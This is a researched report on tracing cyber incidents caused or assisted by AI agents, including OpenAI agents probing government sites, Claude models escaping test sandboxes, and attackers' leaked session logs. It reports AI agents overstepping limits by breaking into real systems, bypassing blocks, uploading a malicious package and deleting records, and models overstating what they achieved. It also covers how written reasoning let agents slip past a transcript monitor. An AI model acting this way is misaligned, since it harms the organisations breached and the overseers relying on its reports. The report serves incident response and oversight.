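Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from a sandbox to reach it. A government that heard about both incidents therefore could not have assumed that stopping one group had stopped the other.

### Why Transluce would not name OpenAI with confidence

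Transluce's method depends on free public services that open a web page on a user's behalf. Agents used these services to reach pages they apparently could not open directly, and the services kept public records of the requests. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied one such service, which checks whether web addresses are dangerous. They collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents, and graded their evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

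Starting in mid-April, thousands of these requests sought many of the same data sources as the agents on the wiki. They stopped on the same day as the wiki activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), Transluce claimed to have directly linked agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own to the hacking attempts on two of the three targeted sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and Data USA, a US statistics site. It did not claim that link for the third, the University of New Mexico's digital library.

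The attribution depended heavily on OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident. Without it, the shared data sources and stopping date would have shown only that two sets of unknown agents were probably related.

Transluce found the Canadian attempts in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages at users' request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 899 requests to the collection search at Library and Archives Canada over the two days. The requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 carried attack code instead of an ordinary query. *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты*, from the Russian-language outlet RTVI, reports that the search service answered the attacks with an empty record page and that Transluce found no sign that any had worked.

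Transluce noted three resemblances to activity from around the same time that it had already attributed to OpenAI: the use of Arquivo.pt, aggressive searching for obscure facts, and probing for weaknesses. It still wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". This caution was justified, because another developer's agents could behave in the same ways. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* has an entry from 14 October describing how models from three other families (MiniMax, GLM and Grok) tried to get past registration requirements and bot checks on websites while answering benchmark questions. Another entry from that date describes searches of historical newspapers, a similar sort of task, with the note "Model and operator unknown".

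Transluce had more specific evidence in a US case. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's website for civil rights data on schools, including a crude, unsuccessful attempt to bypass the site's normal filters. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of those, 99.6% used search terms that fitted a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research problems published by Google. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment.

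The matching question suggests that somebody was grading the agents on finding an obscure fact and had not told them to hack anything. Any company can use a published set of questions, so the match doesn't show who that person worked for. The tag points to OpenAI, although anyone could type the same three letters. An investigator with both clues could reasonably contact OpenAI first and give its staff the tags and their exact times to search for.

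Transluce told the department about the requests on 25 September, 100 days after they occurred. A spokesperson replied that the department had observed no impact on its services, which does not establish whether anyone there had noticed the requests in June.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau data. OpenAI said the agents had accessed public information and it had found no evidence of a compromise. Cable and colleagues give a longer list of sites where agents used aggressive tactics short of hacking, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. The Securities and Exchange Commission is on both lists, so OpenAI has confirmed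 its agents were active at that agency at least.

Canada learned of the attempts on its archive when Transluce reported them on Monday 28 September, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said the next day that it was aware of possible AI agent activity and had no indication that anyone had breached government systems. It added that public government websites regularly receive automated and potentially malicious requests, which don't in themselves mean that an attack has succeeded. The regularity of such requests helps to explain how staff could overlook 13 of them.

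OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It is less clear whether the company accepts that the agents were its own, because press accounts differ. RTVI says OpenAI is aware of reports that its models tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* says the company acknowledged knowing that the models did this. Only the second account would come close to an admission. Neither mentions the attack code.

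### The Medicare portal: OpenAI's records and an unread email

The agent that reached the Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine. The portal publishes aggregate statistics, and according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent at first used it normally. When the portal refused it some information, the agent bypassed the block. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

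Early reports date the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November, puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time. It was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates can be right.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the incident, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The size of the review may excuse the first delay. The second is harder to explain, although OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done.

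The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff found it in a daily sweep at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed on Tuesday that the portal had a weakness. Dnews' Greek report *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα* says that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, five days after the email.

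The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained that OpenAI had given no notice before 10 September. His complaint was fair, since OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before his office knew. But the other nine days would have mattered a lot if the agent had still been in the system. A developer that finds its agent in a government's network needs a contact who will answer at night, and OpenAI either didn't have one in Canberra or didn't use it.

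No Australian body seems to have detected the access before the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The portal was an old system holding data of low sensitivity, which may partly explain why. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and the government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related incidents. Albanese reported no wider compromise of the network, based on the evidence available in September. The minister responsible asked for the data to move to a better-protected platform.

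The government's early assurances about other websites look less reliable. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that agents' dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". One of these was the site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which Help Net Security, reporting Transluce's findings, says agents probed for weaknesses on 20 and 21 June. After a firewall blocked them, they fetched the file they wanted from another of the institute's servers. The file was public, so the harm was slight, but this was not normal use. Information Age later reported that the agent also tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

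The dates also differ, since the attempt Information Age describes came before the Medicare access on 19 June and the scans Transluce found came one and two days after it. Agents may have returned to the institute, or different agents may have tried separately. Either way, officials who treated the Medicare access as the end of the matter would have missed further probing of an Australian government site that weekend.

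### "Consistent with" and "confirmed by logs"

Transluce describes the Canadian attempts as consistent with OpenAI's agents, meaning that those agents could well have left such traces. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other agents would leave the same traces. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI ran half of all the agents doing such research in June, and that these tactics appeared in 60% of its agents' difficult searches and 20% of everyone else's. Among 200 difficult searches, divided equally between the two groups, 60 of OpenAI's and 20 of the others' would fit the pattern. An investigator who blamed OpenAI for every match would be wrong a quarter of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to telephone, but not for making a public accusation.

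A developer's logs can settle whether its model caused a harm. They can also reveal incidents that no outsider has spotted, as happened with Medicare. Transluce's first report named three hacking targets but not the Medicare portal, which an agent did get into. Transluce had warned that its public records were incomplete and that it could not rule out successful attempts by other routes.

The public has not seen OpenAI's logs for either the wiki or the Medicare portal, and has to rely on the company's account. OpenAI's statement that the agents were its own is fairly reliable, because a company has little reason to claim an embarrassing incident that somebody else caused. Its account of how much damage the agents did deserves more checking, because OpenAI has an interest in a reassuring answer. Services Australia was right to test the reported weakness itself and to bring in forensic investigators.

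Each government could have discovered part of this alone. Australia's technicians could have looked for the test file and for unusual access in the server's records, if they had a reason to look and the records still existed. They would have learned that an intruder had got in, and perhaps that it was automated. They could hardly have learned that it was, as Information Age describes it, an internal OpenAI agent running without a public model's usual safeguards.

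Canada's records would probably have shown the requests coming from Portugal, because they passed through Arquivo.pt. Officials who consulted the archive's public records could have found the 899 requests, as Transluce did, but could not have identified the operator behind them.

On the wiki, a government could have made real progress while the agents were still active. Anyone could read the names and messages in June. An official who saw them on 16 June could have called OpenAI and Microsoft that afternoon, with almost a week of heavy activity still to come. It isn't obvious which government should have acted, since the researchers thought the site's infrastructure was Austrian and most of its users were German. A moderator tidying up a forgotten website had no particular reason to call either government.

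Canada can still get a firm answer if OpenAI cooperates. Few people search for Canadian divorces of 1905 to 1911 through a Portuguese archive, so the text and times of the 13 attack requests should be distinctive enough for OpenAI to look up in its records. A match would confirm the attribution, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it unless OpenAI could show that it had kept complete records for 28 May and 9 June.

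## What Anthropic found in its own logs: an espionage campaign and three breached organisations

OpenAI traced the Medicare access to its own agent by searching its records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described several such searches in ways that give a better idea of how long one takes and what it can miss. In autumn 2025 it traced an espionage campaign to accounts held by its customers. In July 2026 it searched old test records and found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

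### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool through which Claude writes and runs programs. The users had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Someone reviewing a single request might well have let it pass, but a vendor can look at all of an account's requests over several days.

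Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data, so they avoided the problem Hugging Face later had when commercial models refused to read attack logs.

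Each victim could have seen only the attack on its own network. Anthropic could see that the same group was attacking about 30 organisations, and it could warn those that didn't yet know. It could also see some of what the human operators did, including approvals that a victim would not have seen. In one sequence that Anthropic published, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in.

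Anthropic estimates from the timing and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter summary, Anthropic adds that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign. The percentage is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work and acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If the group also did work by hand or with another company's model, that work would not appear in the logs and Claude's true share would be lower.

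The logs were also unreliable about the results of the attack. Claude often overstated what it had achieved and occasionally made things up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who counted the successes Claude reported would have counted too many victims. The logs reliably show which commands the model issued, but someone has to check with the target whether they worked.

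The findings vary in strength at the different levels of attribution:

| Question | What Anthropic found | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human? | Claude did most of the work; people chose the targets and approved the main steps | Timing and volume of requests in its logs |
| Which model? | Claude, with no release named | Its logs |
| Which harness? | Claude Code, inside a framework that the attackers had built | Presumably its logs |
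| Which accounts? | Accounts that it has since banned, number not published | Its logs |
| Who was responsible? | A Chinese state-sponsored group, "with high confidence" | Not published |

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for people it has observed abusing AI (Anthropic, 2026). Other investigators therefore can't look the name up in older files, where the same hackers may appear under a different name.

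The claim in the last row of the table needs different evidence from the others. A log can show that an account sent a request, but the person using the account may have given a false name or, as with the dentist, stolen somebody else's access. Linking the accounts to a state would normally require evidence such as payment details, network addresses, working hours, the choice of targets, or intelligence from a government. Anthropic may have had good evidence that it couldn't publish. An official considering a public accusation against China would need to see that evidence, though one who only wanted the accounts closed would not.

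The report can fairly be criticised because outsiders can check very little of it. Security companies often publish technical indicators with findings like these, such as the addresses an intruder used or the traces its tools leave behind, so that others can search their own systems. Anthropic published none. According to the report, Anthropic notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. This may have been enough for the targets Anthropic knew about, but it didn't help any organisation that the same group had attacked without using Claude.

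Anthropic first wrote in its summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Either rate is too fast for a person typing each request, so the argument that a model was working largely by itself still holds, but readers had to take Anthropic's word for both figures.

The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but the threat probably continued in some form. Anthropic saw evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations, and in one published example Claude had created a hidden user account on a victim's system. Only the victim can remove that hidden user or change a stolen password, so closing an account at Anthropic doesn't do either.

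The group could also have moved to another vendor. Its software consisted mostly of freely available hacking tools, which it connected to Claude through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Switching models would have taken some work but probably not a complete rebuild, and Anthropic could not have seen it happen.

### Searching 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin a second search two days later, to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, in which AI agents searched 141,006 runs where Claude could have obtained internet access.

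On Thursday 23 July, the first day of the search, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents across six runs. On Monday it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. It told the public on 30 July.

A developer that knows what to look for can evidently find an incident in about a day. But nobody had been looking, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. The company's recent work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

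The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It extracted access credentials and got into a live database of customer or business records. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

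In the third incident, a more capable model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Its scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 then used to enter the company's live database.

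Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity. PyPI's automated defences removed the package within an hour, but they could not detect that a language model had written it. The security company could in principle have found the package, the leaked credentials and the visit to its database in its own records. Only the transcript linked these to a test, to Mythos 5 and to the model's earlier failed attempts to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.

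### What the search missed

In August, Anthropic was assembling material for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents, when it found a set of test transcripts that the first search had left out. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had known about.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in that run, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. The model then found a way to the internet, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

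Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July search, but it still depends on the first pass flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging those transcripts correctly.

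Greg Casar, a US congressman, had already asked what the 141,006 runs covered. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not fully answered, nor said whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). By 10 September the public knew that there had been others. A government that receives a statement such as "we reviewed 141,006 runs" should ask how many runs there were altogether and how the company chose which to search.

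Anthropic also changed some of its descriptions of the incidents. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had reached a database containing several hundred rows. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes the incident sound much worse. Other corrections made incidents sound less serious. Anthropic had written that the research model penetrated several neighbouring systems, but later clarified that it had tried to enter several and succeeded with only one.

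### Why the models' own explanations were weak evidence

Anthropic's transcripts include the reasoning the models wrote before each action, which no victim could have seen. In July, Anthropic concluded from this reasoning that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it shouldn't have used Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

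In one of the experiments behind this change, Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during the run and showed them one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so once it had started on its plan.

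Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change significantly. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the model was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Anthropic is cautious about how well these edited replays reproduce the original conditions, and investigators should be too. The replays do show that investigators need to check a model's explanation of an attack, much as they would check a suspect's.

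The same reasoning can mislead an automated search. Anthropic replayed the incident through one of its monitors, a language model that checks transcripts after the event for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anyone searching logs for a harmful agent would do well to search both with and without the written reasoning.

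### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A less serious incident came to light in the autumn. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed it might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but didn't mention submitting forms.

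Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. It told the police nine days later and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records.

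The police had the tip in their records all along. But they expect vague messages on a tip line from people who may have seen something, so the wording alone could hardly have shown them that a model had written this one. With the date and text from Anthropic, they could find the entry and confirm what had happened to it.

The tip apparently either fell outside the search of 481 million transcripts or ranked below the incidents Anthropic was looking for. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists other behaviour in the October report, including exploiting basic coding flaws and getting round requirements for fees or access tokens. The affected organisations included the White House. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

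### How far to trust a company's search of its own logs

Anthropic could easily have kept quiet about break-ins that the victims it reached hadn't noticed. As with OpenAI and the Medicare portal, the admission is more reliable than the company's account of the damage or its assurance that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the break-ins. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test that assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, which could be used to check the transcripts.

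Anthropic has since addressed part of this objection. It published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and let METR interview staff. It had said in July that it couldn't yet publish transcripts of the other runs without exposing the organisations involved. That concern is reasonable, but the public can read only one of the seven runs in which a model attacked a real organisation.

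An honest company can also fail to look in the right places. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover those platforms. After finding the gap, the company acknowledged "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A search of its logs for evidence of an attack could likewise fail if nobody remembered that a particular system kept its own logs.

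Finally, a search works only if the logs still exist. Anthropic could find the January break-in in the summer because it still had the transcripts from its own tests. It may not keep customers' conversations as long, because customers have privacy interests that don't arise in tests. An official who suspects a customer's agent should ask the vendor on the first day to preserve its records for the hours in question, even if nobody yet knows which account to search.

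## Attacks identified from what the attackers left behind

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a record of each session on the computer where they run. An attacker who leaves that computer open to strangers therefore exposes much of what the vendor could see. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the network company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes a large collection of these records, which Talos has because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Investigators have also found model names written into malicious programs.

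Both kinds of evidence let investigators name the model without asking its vendor. What they learned about the account and the person varied much more:

| Case | Evidence | Model | Account | Person or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies, from December 2025 | Conversations with Claude and scripts it wrote | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Anthropic banned accounts after the discovery | Unknown |
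| At least 14 companies, 2026 | More than 1,000 session logs | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude installation stolen from a developer | A novice in Addis Ababa |
| More than 460 targets, 2026 | Session logs, settings and access keys | DeepSeek, in the Hermes Agent harness | Access keys exposed, account not public | Two aliases and a city, Zhuhai |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | The program itself | Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on Hugging Face | Probably stolen access tokens | APT28, with moderate confidence |
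| MalTerminal, 2025 | The program itself | GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PromptLock, 2025 | The program itself | gpt-oss:20b, run locally | None | University researchers |

### The Mexican conversations

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the Mexican break-ins affected nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. The Israeli start-up Gambit Security found the evidence, which included long conversations with Claude about the attack, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker had claimed to be looking for flaws for a reward, and Claude objected to instructions about deleting logs and command history. The attacker evidently knew that records could be incriminating, but still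 left these conversations publicly accessible.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. But Gambit published its findings on 24 February, after the campaign had run for two and a half months.

None of this evidence has led to a publicly named attacker. Chocron and colleagues describe a lone operator, while Live Science refers to a small group. Gambit also brought in Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, to study the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written scripts. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracked and calls the adversary unknown.

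The files did show how the attacker divided the work. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and refined the tools, while OpenAI's models processed the stolen information and produced reports in Spanish. A government trying to stop the attack would have had to contact both vendors, because bans by Anthropic alone would have left the attacker with access to GPT.

How much the attacker stole is still disputed. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Claude's claims of success can't settle this, since it overstated its results in the GTG-1002 campaign. Dragos' review supports Gambit's account of the water utility, but Dragos appears to have reread the recovered files without checking the agencies' own systems. Comparing a sample of the supposedly stolen records with the originals would be more convincing.

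### A stolen copy of Claude

The security research group OpenAnalysis (OALABS) got its evidence from a friend whose server an attacker had taken over and was using to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Cleaning it first would probably have destroyed the evidence.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. The logs recorded the exact version of both models. Like Hugging Face's analysts, the researchers ran into a commercial model's safeguards, in their case while using Claude to build a tool for sorting the logs.

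The account was harder to interpret. The Claude installation belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. An intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to another machine on 16 February. Judging by the logs, the developer and the attacker both used this installation, so looking up the account might well have led Anthropic to the developer instead of the attacker.

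The stolen folder also contained months of the developer's own sessions, so OALABS had to put all the sessions in chronological order to see where the innocent work ended. The order also matters for identifying the attacker. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the logs included work on a résumé and job applications. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the logs revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa. But a résumé in a stolen folder could easily belong to the victim, so investigators need to date it before they name anyone.

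Even these full records, which documented at least 14 breaches, didn't show whether the attacker had made any money, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The findings also came late for those 14 companies, appearing in June, about four months after the theft of the installation.

### An agent that exposed its operator

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got its evidence because the attacking agent made a mistake. In response to a command from its operator, the agent started a file server from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This put the operator's whole workspace on the internet, including settings, access keys, target lists and session logs.

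Unit 42 used these files to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. The settings showed that the agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's servers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but this operator was using them as a customer, so DeepSeek could presumably have matched the exposed keys to an account. Unit 42 does not report any action by DeepSeek.

Unit 42 also used the logs to separate the agent's work from the operator's manual work. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, abandoned one line of attack and chose another, with no recovered instructions beyond the original task. It didn't break into anything. The confirmed successes all came from the manual work, including data stolen from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems. An official told only that DeepSeek was behind a campaign against more than 460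 targets would have blamed the model for damage a person had done.

Unit 42 placed the operator in Zhuhai, China, citing the operator's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. This conventional detective work would have been just as useful if no AI had been involved. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* dates the report to 30 July, 84 days after the recovered session, although Unit 42 may have identified the model much sooner.

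OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safety systems had flagged repeated forbidden requests, and that it had already disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared anything with it. The operator had set up Codex to go through an intermediary, which may be why OpenAI doesn't sound certain of the link.

### How much depended on carelessness

Each of the three identifications depended on a mistake by the attacker. Without it, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' systems, and would have had to infer the model from the agent's behaviour. The operator Unit 42 investigated revealed the use of DeepSeek by mistake, but was otherwise fairly careful and had limited what Codex stored. As a result, Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations and could not verify what the operator had done with Codex.

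Nobody knows how often attackers make such mistakes, because the collections omit attackers who don't make them. These omissions also limit what the collections can show about attackers in general. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports Talos' finding that hackers mostly use closed models, whose weights are not public. But Talos studied computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which mainly connect to closed models. Attackers who run open-weight models with other software would rarely appear in that sample.

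A government can't count on an attacker making a mistake, but looking for one takes little effort. VPNCentral recommends that responders collect agents' session logs and search compromised servers for copied agent folders. They should do this before they wipe the machines.

### Programs that name their model

A malicious program that calls a model while it runs needs the model's name and the address for reaching it. Investigators who obtain a copy of the program can often read both, even if the attacker has been careful with logs.

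In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, identified within a week the exact AI model that a malicious program was using and the company hosting it. On 10 July it learned of emails to government bodies, purportedly from a ministry official, that carried the program, which it named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) explains that the program sent fixed written descriptions to the model Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's servers. The model turned these into commands, which the program ran to collect documents and information about the computer. CERT-UA published its notice on 17 July.

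CERT-UA was less certain about which group was responsible. It connected the activity with APT28, which it also calls UAC-0001, "with a moderate level of confidence". SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from the state agency that CERT-UA belongs to, repeats that level of confidence and says Russian special services control the group. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA gave no reasons. The model can hardly have been one of them, since Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and anyone can use it. The email account and the servers controlling the program were also poor clues, because the attackers had taken them over from other people.

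Google provides better support. It says it identified APT28 using the same program, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, in June, before CERT-UA had heard of the emails. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same program and also attributes it to APT28. But the catalogue relies on published reports, so its entry isn't a third independent finding.

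The program probably used stolen access tokens, according to Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools*. Hugging Face could have revoked those tokens, which would have disabled the copies of the program that relied on them.

Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne used this dependence on tokens and keys to search for similar programs. Vendors' keys have different, recognisable formats, so investigators who find a key inside a program can tell which vendor to ask about the account. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. A key alone doesn't make a program malicious, so the researchers also looked for written instructions to a model and used language models to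 judge the intent behind them.

One of the programs researchers found, MalTerminal, uses GPT-4 to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack. It could be a demonstration or a tool for testing defences.

PromptLock caused a mistaken alarm of this kind. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as AI-powered ransomware. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* identifies its model as gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that PromptLock runs locally through a program called Ollama. The model was correctly identified, but PromptLock turned out to come from university research, so there was no criminal campaign to stop.

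Reading the code more closely might not have prevented the mistake, because a working research prototype can contain the same instructions and call the same model as a criminal's program. Investigators needed evidence from outside the file, such as a victim, a ransom demand or somebody who recognised the work. CERT-UA didn't have this problem with LAMEHUG, which had arrived in government inboxes. In its own list of such programs, Google marks PROMPTSTEAL as "observed in operations" and a file-encrypting program as only experimental. A government that receives a sample with no known victim should investigate it but has no reason yet to announce an attack.

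### When the model runs on private machines

If PromptLock had been a real attack, officials would have had no account to suspend and no vendor logs to request, because the model ran locally. The model's developer can remove the weights from its website, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

How long the attack lasts then depends on the operator and the machines. To end it, responders have to find the computers that run the model or the harness and get somebody to switch them off. A hosting company, a cloud provider or the police could do this, but there may be nobody willing to if the machines are in an uncooperative country.

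Sometimes the machines belong to another victim who would be glad to help. SiliconANGLE describes suspected activity by UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group that Google saw deploying open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. Techzine, reporting the same finding, says the group did this to evade the monitoring on commercial services. The owner of such a system can shut the model down if somebody notices it, and the first sign might be an unexplained bill for computing power.

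Responders should copy a machine's contents before switching it off, because the harness's local records may be the only session log. They should also expect the attacks to resume, since an operator who still has the weights can start the same model on another machine without opening a new account.

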